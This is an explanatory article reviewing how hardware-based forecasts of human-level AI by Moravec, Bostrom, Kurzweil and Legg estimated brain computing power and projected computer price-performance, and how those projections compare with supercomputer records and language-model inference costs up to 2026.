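# The track record of early hardware-based forecasts of human-level AI

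## What the forecasts were and how they worked

Hardware-based forecasts of human-level AI rely mainly on estimates of when computers will match the processing power of the human brain. Human-level AI here means a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does, then projects the falling price of computing to find when that speed will become affordable. Some writers call these forecasts compute-centric. The usual alternative is a judgment-based forecast, in which a person or panel names a date from an overall sense of the field's progress, without an explicit model.

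The best-known hardware-based forecasts appeared between the late 1980s and about 2010. Many of the predicted dates fall between 2010 and the early 2030s, so by December 2026 a good share of them can be compared with events.

### The forecasters

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began this line of work as a student. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004), he recalled that his stereo vision experiments in the early 1970s had shown him that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even that one function in real time, let alone the work of a whole nervous system. He revised his figures several times over the next 25 years. The version that appears most often below is from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998).

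Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in 1998. He took Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power as a lower bound, added a much higher estimate of his own, and worked out when supercomputers would reach each.

Ray Kurzweil is an inventor whose teams built early machines for reading printed text aloud. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treated the falling price of computing as one example of technology's general tendency to speed up its own progress.

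Shane Legg was a machine-learning researcher in London who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. He reviewed his predictions on his blog at the end of each year. His forecast fits the pattern least well of the four, because *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg 2009) extrapolated the speed of supercomputers but gave no figure for the brain, and he relied heavily on his reading of neuroscience and machine learning to choose a date.

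### The view they opposed

When Moravec started, most AI researchers did not think hardware was the problem. John McCarthy, who named the field and supervised Moravec at Stanford, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. According to Moravec, McCarthy joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared computers with animal nervous systems, found that the computers fell short by a factor of about a million, and blamed the gap for AI's disappointing progress. He drew an analogy to aircraft, which are very hard to design around a weak engine. With enough power, he wrote, "anything will fly," and engineers can then improve even a bad design. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, replied that current ideas were not guaranteed to produce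 human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought the computers of the day could reach it if programmed well enough, but granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

Moravec had written that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false" and proposed a way to check it. He calculated from Moravec's estimates that fully processing one picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points should take about 160,000 seconds (a little under two days), or about nine hours on a newer computer. If the method existed, someone should therefore be able to show it working, though slowly.

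Speed alone does not answer this objection, but Moravec could reply that researchers find methods by trial and error, and that slow machines limit how many trials they can run. In his 1976 essay, he argued that faster computers would let people compare rival schemes by experiment. In 1998 he added that some vision programs had run for an hour at a time on computers a thousand times too slow for practical use, and that for anything much more elaborate "research careers are too short".

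McCarthy did not change his mind. In a set of slides, McCarthy (2004) said that another factor of 1,000 in computer speed would not bring human-level AI, and gave his own forecast as "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". In his view, if a program needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its designers do not understand how to do the task efficiently, and he gave chess programs as an example.

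Moravec replied in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) that this position can seem plausible for reasoning but is "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second. He also offered an explanation for AI's slow decades that did not assume the field lacked an Einstein. Computing became much cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but AI groups were also buying ever cheaper machines. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he traced the decline from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. The two trends cancelled out, so the typical AI program ran at about one million instructions per second throughout the period, which he rated as the brainpower of an insect.

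Whether anyone can forecast a date also depends on which side of the dispute is right. If the shortage is one of computing power, forecasters can extrapolate a long trend. They have no such trend for the arrival of fundamental ideas, and McCarthy concluded that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving makes the related point that it is probably easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in 20 years than which computer architecture will supply it.

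### Units

Computer speed can be measured in operations per second (ops), where an operation is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers. One million instructions per second is 1 MIPS. Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 ops, by scaling up from the retina. Kurzweil instead counted neurons and connections, as did Bostrom for his upper bound.

Later work mostly counts floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP means the total number of these operations, and FLOP/s means the number per second (older texts, including Legg's, write FLOPS for the rate). A machine that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s for one day performs about 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP. An instruction and a floating-point operation are not quite the same amount of work, but the forecasters reasoned in powers of ten and ignored the difference.

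The difference between a total and a rate matters because modern AI systems are trained first and used afterwards. Training adjusts a model's internal settings using large amounts of data, and the total computation this takes, called training compute, is measured in FLOP. Running the finished model requires a certain speed, measured in FLOP/s. A brain estimate is a rate, so it applies to running a model. Moravec was aware of this distinction, and expected factories to train robot minds on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, then copy the results into each robot. His forecast date is for the computer that runs the trained mind.

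People use the term "Moore's law" loosely. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. Bostrom complained that it was no longer clear what the law meant, since people quoted different doubling times and switched from circuit density to computer speed. He proposed restating it as exponential growth in price-performance, the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Kurzweil and Moravec plotted the same quantity.

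### The date formula

With these terms the shared method fits on one line:

t = t₀ + D × log₂( N / (B × p₀) )

- N is the brain estimate, in operations per second.
- p₀ is price-performance in the starting year t₀, in operations per second per dollar.
- B is the budget, the price at which the forecaster thinks the machine becomes relevant.
- D is the doubling time of price-performance, in years.

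The product B × p₀ is the computing speed the budget buys at the start. Dividing N by this speed gives the factor by which it falls short. The base-2 logarithm converts that factor into a number of doublings, and multiplying by D converts the doublings into years. The result, t, is the hardware date, the year in which brain-equivalent computing power becomes available at the chosen price. Kurzweil's equation is more elaborate because he thought the doubling time was itself shrinking, but it serves the same purpose.

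By Moravec's figures, a personal computer of 1997 ran at about 100 MIPS, and the target was 100 million MIPS. Closing that million-fold gap takes about 20 doublings, since 2^20 is roughly a million. Moravec reported three doubling times for different periods, each of which gives a different hardware date: two years in the decades after the war, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

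| Doubling time | Time for 20 doublings | Hardware date | Delay if N is ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 years | 2017 | 3.3 years |
| 18 months | 30 years | 2027 | 5 years |
| 24 months | 40 years | 2037 | 6.6 years |

The example rounds the price to $1,000. In *Power and Presence* Moravec priced such machines at "a few thousand dollars", and a price of $3,000 would add about one and a half doublings. He also reported a doubling time of 12 months, the fastest row, but still put the hardware date in the 2020s rather than at the date that row gives.

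The last column shows why the method looked robust. Nobody knew N to within a factor of ten, but a tenfold error is only 3.3 doublings. Bostrom noted that raising his upper estimate tenfold would add three to five years. In a discussion printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil said that if his brain estimate was off by a factor of a thousand, his forecast would be delayed by nine years, and a factor of a billion would delay it by twenty-six. In 2001 he put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected that speed for $1,000 around 2023. When he halved the estimate in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he kept the same year.

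The logarithm does not shrink errors in the doubling time, which multiplies the number of doublings still to come. Going from 12 to 24 months in the table moves the date by 20 years, as much as a millionfold error in N would with a 12-month doubling time. Kurzweil's reassurance that an error of a billion would delay the date by only a quarter of a century also assumes that computers keep improving at the same rate for those extra years.

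The forecast date depends heavily on the chosen hardware budget. Moravec used $1,000 because he thought no one would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Bostrom looked at the fastest supercomputers and later suggested $100 million as the relevant sum. A budget 100,000 times larger requires 16 to 17 fewer doublings, which brings the date forward by about 25 years at 18 months per doubling. This is the main reason Bostrom could start from Moravec's figure for the brain and arrive at a hardware date between 2004 and 2008.

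### From the hardware date to the AI date

Human-level AI needs software as well as a fast enough computer, so the year it arrives (the AI date) may be later than the hardware date. The simplest way to allow for this is to add a lag of some years for software. Kurzweil wrote in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by around 2020 and that the software would be largely mastered by 2029, a lag of nine years. He called processing power "a necessary but not sufficient condition".

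The other forecasters treated the step from hardware to AI differently. Moravec thought the growth of computing power set the pace for the arrival of intelligent machines, which leaves little room for a lag between the two. Bostrom estimated software separately, based on progress in neuroscience, so his date for AI depends on whichever comes later, the hardware or the software. By the end of 2009, Legg had concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. His view on algorithms was close to McCarthy's, though Legg was willing to name a year.

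Anyone looking back at these forecasts can ask whether they came closer to events than the judgment-based forecasts of the same period and, if so, whether that was for the reasons the forecasters gave. The second question matters because errors in the formula can cancel. A forecaster in 1997 who expected 20 doublings at 18 months each would have named 2027, and so would one who expected 30 doublings at 12 months each, even though the second forecaster's brain estimate would have been a thousand times the first's. An accurate date is therefore weak evidence for the numbers behind it, and the brain estimate, the hardware projection and the step from hardware to AI each need a separate check.

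## Estimating the computing power of the brain

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power, N in the date formula, by scaling up an estimate for the retina. Kurzweil counted neurons and their connections, as did Bostrom for his upper bound. Their estimates range from 10^14 to about 10^17 ops.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, later reviewed both kinds of estimate for Coefficient Giving in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), consulting more than 30 experts. He looked for a computing speed that would be enough to do any task the brain can do, given the right software. He did not claim that it was the smallest such speed, or that the brain itself performs that many operations per second.

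### Scaling up from the retina

The retina is the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec chose it because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and because roboticists had written programs that did something similar. It sends its output to the brain through the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibers. In Moravec's account, each fiber reports on one small patch of the image and signals an edge or a movement there. The calculation has four steps:

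1. Each image requires a million detections, one per fiber.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, which makes 100 million instructions per image.
3. The retina handles about ten images per second, so a computer needs 10^9 ops (1,000 MIPS) to keep up with it.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which brings the total to 10^14 ops.

This estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, or nerve cells. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, conceded that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

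The figure of 10^14 was Moravec's third estimate. He later recalled that in the 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 ops. Colleagues found even this horribly pessimistic, since their own machines ran a million times slower. In the mid-1980s, while preparing his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated 10^9 ops for the retina and scaled that up by the number of neurons to get 10^13 for the brain. Carlsmith attributes 10^14 to that book, but Moravec's own account gives 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose to 10^14.

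His forecast date hardly changed. In the 1980s he expected 10^13 ops in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he expected 10^14 ops in a $1,000 computer by about 2030. The later target requires a hundred times as much speed per dollar, but by then he had found that the cost of computing was falling faster than before.

The choice of scaling factor matters a good deal, as Carlsmith's collection of ratios shows:

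| Scaled by | Ratio of brain to retina | Brain estimate, starting from 10^9 ops |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

The range for mass is wide because estimates of the retina's weight differ. Moravec used 0.02 grams, while the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated 0.4 grams. Sarpeshkar's figure lowers the brain estimate to about 4 × 10^12 ops, below the neuron-count result that Moravec was trying to correct.

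Moravec's estimate also depends on whether the retina is a fair sample of the brain. The economist Robin Hanson opened a published exchange about Moravec's article, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson 1998), and complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections. According to Carlsmith, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg thought that the retina is so specialized and regular that it could bias the result, and that volumes are not comparable between tissues with different structures. He preferred to scale by neuron count. Moravec answered that vision is so important that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average nerve tissue, in which case his method would overestimate the brain's computing power. Bostrom similarly argued that edge detection, as a low-level task, is probably better optimized than higher thought.

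Other differences suggest that Moravec's estimate is too low. The retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain does, and it has fewer connections and less feedback. It also does more than detect edges and motion, and Moravec's estimate includes no computing power for its other functions. Neuroscientists have found that the retina can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash did not come, adapt to changes in lighting and suppress vision during rapid eye movements.

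Two research groups have since trained neural networks to predict the pulses of the retina's output cells. Carlsmith roughly estimated that, scaled up, such networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for one whole retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure, and 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for a brain. He gave these numbers little weight because predicting every pulse is a different task from extracting the useful information, and nobody had tried to find the smallest network that would work. He also noted that an image classifier can sort ten photographs a second into 1,000 categories using about 10^10 FLOP/s. One of the retina networks needs twice that for a patch of 50 by 50 points. Moravec's estimates of the computing power needed for robot vision are probably the more reliable half of his calculation, and the computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that he expected them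 to be accurate.

### Counting synapses

Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which act on other neurons at junctions called synapses. The counting method multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes each receives per second and by the number of operations needed to reproduce each spike's effect.

Kurzweil's estimate predates the 1999 book that made it well known. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a column for a library magazine, Kurzweil (1992) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5 × 10^3 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. He rounded the result, 2.5 × 10^17, to 10^17 ops, in effect counting each bit as one operation. He thought the true value could not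 be much higher but might be much lower.

Both men almost certainly set the firing rate too high. In a 2005 book Kurzweil worked from a reset time of five milliseconds, which corresponds to 200 uses per second. That is a limit on how often a connection could work, and neurons on average fire far less often. Carlsmith relied mainly on evidence about energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie had estimated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can afford an average of about 0.16 spikes per second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Putting his rate into the two older calculations and leaving everything else alone gives very different totals:

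| | Synapses | Original rate per second | Operations per spike | Original result | Result at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15 |

This correction lowers Kurzweil's count to Moravec's figure or below, and leaves Bostrom's 2.5 to 25 times higher than Moravec's. Much of the original gap between the two methods therefore came from a mistaken input.

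The number of operations per spike is less certain. If a spike just raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, a computer can reproduce the effect with one addition. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations, to cover the more gradual electrical effects at a synapse and the changes involved in learning.

### Does a spike count measure useful computation?

A count of this kind may include activity that does no useful computing. Carlsmith illustrated this with the Nvidia V100, a computer chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors that runs through about 10^9 clock cycles per second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per cycle, for a total of 2 × 10^19 operations per second. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the count would be too high by a factor of 200,000.

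The brain may also use many neurons to do the same work. Carlsmith cites evidence that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. Bostrom had already suggested that large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to be detectable above the noise. A digital computer doesn't have this noise, so it could do the same work without the duplication. This was Bostrom's main reason for calling 10^17 an upper bound, and it is also why Moravec could hope to replace a thousand neurons with one efficient program.

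Bostrom noted, however, that engineers can write the efficient program only if they know what the thousand neurons do. If they could learn this only by first building a complete artificial brain, the first human-level machine would need computing power closer to the larger figure.

Other researchers think synapse counts leave out most of what the brain does. Tim Dettmers (2015), a machine-learning researcher, argued that neurons learn even when they do not fire, that proteins inside them process a great deal of information, and that neurons adjust their genetic activity to make the proteins a task requires. He put the brain at about 10^21 FLOP/s. A 2020 experiment by David Beniaguev and colleagues lends his estimate some support. They trained a neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and Carlsmith estimated that the network used about 10^7 FLOP per millisecond.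 At that rate, 10^11 neurons would also require about 10^21 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith answered that events inside a cell affect behavior only if they change the signals the cell sends to other cells. Many of the chemical processes are also slow, taking seconds or minutes, so a simulation might need to update them only rarely. He acknowledged that this argument was not conclusive. He also considered a limit from physics. Erasing one bit requires a minimum amount of energy, and at body temperature the brain's 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. An ordinary 8-bit operation erases at least eight bits, so an ideal conventional computer running on the brain's energy could perform about 10^21 such operations per second. Dettmers' figure would put the brain right at this limit. The limit is not strict, since the brain need not use anything like ordinary arithmetic, but most of the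 experts Carlsmith asked thought the true requirement was well below it.

### The chess cross-check

Moravec thought computer chess supported his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used specialized chips to examine 200 million positions per second. Chess programs on general-purpose computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so a general-purpose computer would have needed 3.2 × 10^12 ops, or about 3 million MIPS, to match Deep Blue. This is about 1/30 of the 10^14 ops Moravec estimated for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the close match between the two players supported the retina estimate.

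Moravec had no measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. He got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the brain estimate he wanted to check, so a different estimate would have produced a different fraction. A brain of 10^13 ops implies that Kasparov used about a third of his capacity, and one of 10^15 ops implies about 1/300. Neither fraction is obviously absurd, since humans did not evolve to play chess. The brain estimate itself is not circular, because the retina calculation behind it does not depend on chess. But the chess comparison is a circular test of that estimate, because it would have seemed to succeed for a wide range of estimates.

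At best, the match gives a minimum for the brain's computing power: Kasparov cannot have used more than his whole brain, so the brain should be capable of at least 3 × 10^12 ops. Even this holds only if playing chess at that level takes about the same amount of computation by any method, and people and programs of the time used very different methods. Kurzweil wrote in his 1992 column that a chess master memorizes about 50,000 situations and has time to consider no more than a few dozen positions, while a program works through between a million and a billion for each move. Deep Blue needed its speed because it relied on this kind of brute search, which Kasparov did not use.

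The difficulty is clearer with arithmetic. Moravec rated human calculating ability at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one operation per second. By the reasoning he applied to chess, people do sums with an efficiency below 10^-14. Carlsmith doubted that the computation a board game requires is a good guide to the neural resources people use to play it. He thought object recognition was a fairer test because the brain evolved to do it. Moravec also checked his estimate by comparing the brain's memory with its speed, but this check depends on a guess of one byte per synapse.

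### Where the estimates stand after Carlsmith's review

Carlsmith found it plausible that matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and put the probability that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%. The low end of the range corresponds to one operation per spike at each synapse, and the high end to 100. He got the same range by estimating the computation needed to determine whether each neuron fires. The simplest model he considered needs about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, and a fairly detailed electrical model needs about a million.

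He also tried Moravec's approach on the visual cortex, using modern image classifiers instead of edge detectors. This gave 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, though he described some of the inputs as made up. Other writers who scaled up from a single skill got lower figures. Eric Drexler, a technology researcher, used speech recognition and machine translation, and his numbers imply 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Kurzweil derived 10^14 from a program that locates sounds. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that an estimate from early auditory processing had agreed with Moravec's.

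Moravec's 10^14 lies toward the bottom of Carlsmith's range, Kurzweil's original figure is near the top, and Bostrom's rounded upper bound is at the upper edge. This is a respectable result for calculations from the 1990s, but the range is very wide, and the evidence for it is less varied than the number of estimates suggests. Most of the synapse counts use the same approach, so a flaw in it would affect them all. Carlsmith found that experts' views often depended on whether they started from a simple model or from the full complexity of the cell, and he suspected that the people he spoke to leaned toward lower figures. Neuroscientists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions.

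A range from 10^13 to 10^17 spans 13.3 doublings, which would take 13 years if price-performance doubles every 12 months, 20 years at 18 months and 27 years at 24 months. Two people who agreed completely about the future of computer hardware could therefore disagree by a couple of decades about when it would match the brain.

### What language models cost to run

Today's language models allow a comparison that was not open to the forecasters. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the numerical settings that training adjusts. For each token the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter in use:

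FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only these active parameters count toward the computation. The leading companies generally do not publish how many active parameters their models have. A model with 10^11 to 10^12 active parameters that writes 50 tokens per second would run at 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The top of that range equals Moravec's figure for the brain.

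The best argument for taking this seriously comes from how Carlsmith frames the question. If a machine does a task at 10^14 FLOP/s, then 10^14 FLOP/s is enough for that task, and we can know this without settling how neurons work. His examples of human tasks included solving a complex software problem within an hour and earning a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours. Language models now do work of this kind. Developers sometimes run many copies at once on a hard problem, which multiplies the computation used, but getting from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP/s would take a thousand copies. The computation needed to run these models therefore counts against the higher brain estimates, at least as estimates of what intellectual work requires.

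They are much weaker evidence for the retina method. Moravec's figure covered all human behavior, including seeing and moving, and a model that writes text does only part of this. The match also depends on the speed one chooses. At three or four tokens per second, which is about how fast people speak, the same models would need only about 10^12 to 10^13 FLOP/s. Companies choose a model's size and speed based on what their chips can handle and what customers will pay, and have no reason to aim for the speed of a brain.

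The agreement also seems accidental, because the two estimates multiply very different factors to reach similar products. A model with 10^12 active parameters has at least 100 times fewer connections than a brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, but it uses each one 50 times per second, while a synapse receives a spike perhaps once a second or less. FLOP/s is also only part of what a computer needs, since chips running language models often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

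Finally, models reached this speed well before they could do most of what they do now. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and used all of them for every token. At 50 tokens per second, it ran at about 1.75 × 10^13 FLOP/s, within a factor of six of Moravec's estimate, but it was far from human-level AI. Later models can do far more at similar speeds, largely because their developers used much more compute to train them.

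## Projecting the price and speed of computers

All four forecasters took their doubling times from the history of computing. Moravec and Kurzweil tracked how much computing speed $1,000 could buy, while Bostrom and Legg tracked the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer, whatever it cost.

### How each forecaster extrapolated

Moravec gathered prices and speeds for 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 and plotted how many MIPS $1,000 would buy. That number grew a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two years. Growth sped up again after 1980. Moravec treated this acceleration as a trend in its own right and thought the doubling time might well keep shrinking.

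Moravec knew that many engineers disagreed with his projection. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip measured about 3 micrometers, experienced people had warned that heat, radiation and random variation between components would soon end progress. The industry solved these problems, and progress sped up. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, as details approached 0.1 micrometers. Moravec expected them to be wrong too, because companies with enough money at stake would again turn laboratory ideas into products.

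Moravec's forecasts were more cautious than his chart. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he assumed a thousandfold improvement every twenty years, a two-year doubling time, and expected brain-equivalent hardware in less than fifty years. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he allowed two or three decades to close the millionfold gap, even with yearly doublings.

Kurzweil plotted 49 machines and found a similar bend, with a doubling time of three years early in the century, two years in the middle and one year at the end. He also built a model to explain it. The speed of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and faster computers help people learn more. On those two assumptions alone, speed grows exponentially. Kurzweil then added that spending on computing also grows exponentially, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to speed multiplied by spending. The result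 is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially:

W = W₀ × exp(k × e^(ct))

Here W is knowledge, t is time, and k and c are constants. The algebra in the 2001 essay goes wrong at the last step and produces an exponent that grows only with the square of time, but *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* has the correct form. The curve he fitted to his data was a true double exponential in both versions:

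calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. The model's weak point is its assumption that each addition to knowledge adds as much speed as the one before, which leaves out the possibility that progress gets harder. Bostrom noted that a new chip already took about 400 engineers, that a modern factory could cost over $2 billion, and that progress could slow if funding stopped growing.

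Bostrom calculated dates for doubling times of both 12 and 18 months, without choosing between them. He started from the fastest machine of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. He thought Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. Speeds might keep doubling after 2012, but a forecaster would have to argue this from what was physically feasible, not from the past trend. Physical feasibility can show what engineers could build, but not when they will build it. His dates for 10^17 ops, 2015 to 2024, are all later than 2012.

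In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg graphed the LINPACK scores of the fastest computers of the previous 50 years. LINPACK is a benchmark in which computers solve a very large set of linear equations. He added two supercomputers then under construction and a machine that IBM was discussing for 2019, and predicted 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020. He expected 10^20 before 2030 even if growth slowed a bit. Such a rise over ten years means doubling about every 18 months. Legg had been skeptical of Kurzweil's double exponential. His data partly changed his mind about the past, but he thought the pattern was unlikely to last much longer.

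### The scores

Chips can usually do far more operations per second on numbers stored in fewer bits, but those numbers are less precise. A 64-bit number is precise to about 16 decimal digits, and a 16-bit number to about three. LINPACK requires 64-bit accuracy. The dates below for the fastest machine are based on LINPACK scores unless marked otherwise in the table, and those for home computers are based on manufacturers' peak speeds.

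| Forecaster | Projection | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 ops for $10 million | Before 2010 | 2003, for about $6 million |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 ops for $1,000 | By 2030 | 2020, at 32 bits |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 ops in home computers | Before 2030 | 2018 at 16 bits, 2025 at 32 bits, not yet at 64 bits |
| Bostrom | 10^14 ops, fastest machine | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
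| Bostrom | 10^17 ops, fastest machine | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 per second for $4,000 | 2019 | Not yet |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 per second, fastest machine | 2010 | 2013 |
| Legg | 10^18 FLOP/s, fastest machine | 2020 | 2022 |
| Legg | 10^20 FLOP/s, fastest machine | Before 2030 | 2.2 × 10^18 so far; about 2024 at 16 bits |

Moravec's 1988 projection for a $10 million machine came true about seven years early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a cluster of 1,100 Apple desktop computers for about $6 million, which Moravec called a record low cost. TOP500, a project that ranks supercomputers, lists its speed as 10,280 billion FLOP/s. Moravec also projected in 1988 that a $1,000 personal computer would reach the same speed by 2030, although he later remembered the price as $10,000. Sony's PlayStation 5 went on sale in 2020 for $499 with a peak speed of the same 10,280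 billion FLOP/s. The two machines are not really equal, because the console's figure is a theoretical peak at 32 bits and the cluster's was measured on the LINPACK benchmark, but the console came out ten years before Moravec's projected date.

One of his older projections was also accurate. At the end of the 1970s, when he estimated the brain's computing power at 10^12 ops, he thought an effort on the scale of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce a supercomputer of that speed in about 20 years. The 1.5 × 10^12 ops machine in Bostrom's article was ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia, one of those laboratories.

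### The fastest machine

| Date | Machine | LINPACK speed (FLOP/s) | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | ASCI Red | 1.5 × 10^12 | |
| October 2005 | Blue Gene/L | 2.6 × 10^14 | 13 months |
| November 2012 | Titan | 1.8 × 10^16 | 14 months |
| June 2018 | Summit | 1.2 × 10^17 | 24 months |
| June 2022 | Frontier | 1.1 × 10^18 | 15 months |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2.2 × 10^18 | 48 months |

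The speeds for ASCI Red and Blue Gene/L come from Bostrom. The record speed doubled about every 13 months until 2012, near the fast end of his range, and has doubled every 23 months on average since then. The slowdown began almost exactly at his fifteen-year limit, which is partly luck, since he had no particular mechanism in mind for 2012. His date for 10^17 ops held despite the slowdown because faster growth in the early years had put the record ahead of the 18-month projection.

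Shorter-range projections were not always more accurate. In 2000 Bostrom thought hardware was ahead of schedule because IBM planned to finish its Blue Gene computer, capable of over 10^15 operations per second, around 2005. Kurzweil cited the same plan. The Blue Gene/L of 2005 reached about a quarter of that speed, and no machine passed 10^15 operations per second on the LINPACK benchmark until 2008.

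Computers reached Legg's first target about a year and a half late. The fastest listed computer at the end of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, ran at 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The official list may overstate the delay, since China has several machines of the 10^18 class but had stopped submitting them (insideHPC, *TOP500*, 2025). Press reports dated the earliest of these machines to 2021.

His second target now looks out of reach on the same measure. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists the Chinese machine at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the record was unchanged on the next list, in November. Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s by the end of 2029 would require five and a half doublings in about three years. At the average pace since 2012, it would take until about 2037.

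The list has also become a poor guide to where the world's computing power is. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that only 27 of the 500 systems in November 2026 were new, the fewest in the list's history. According to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), the organizers think growth has moved to the large clusters that companies build for AI. The combined speed of all 500 machines rose 4.4% in six months and would take eight years to double at that rate. By contrast, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the amount of AI computing power added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, though much of that growth comes from higher spending. Epoch puts the installed total at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips.

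One H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them reach 10^20. xAI switched on a cluster of that size in 2024. If a machine like this counts, Legg's forecast for 2030 came true about six years early. But he had plotted LINPACK scores, and on that measure the fastest machine is still 45 times too slow.

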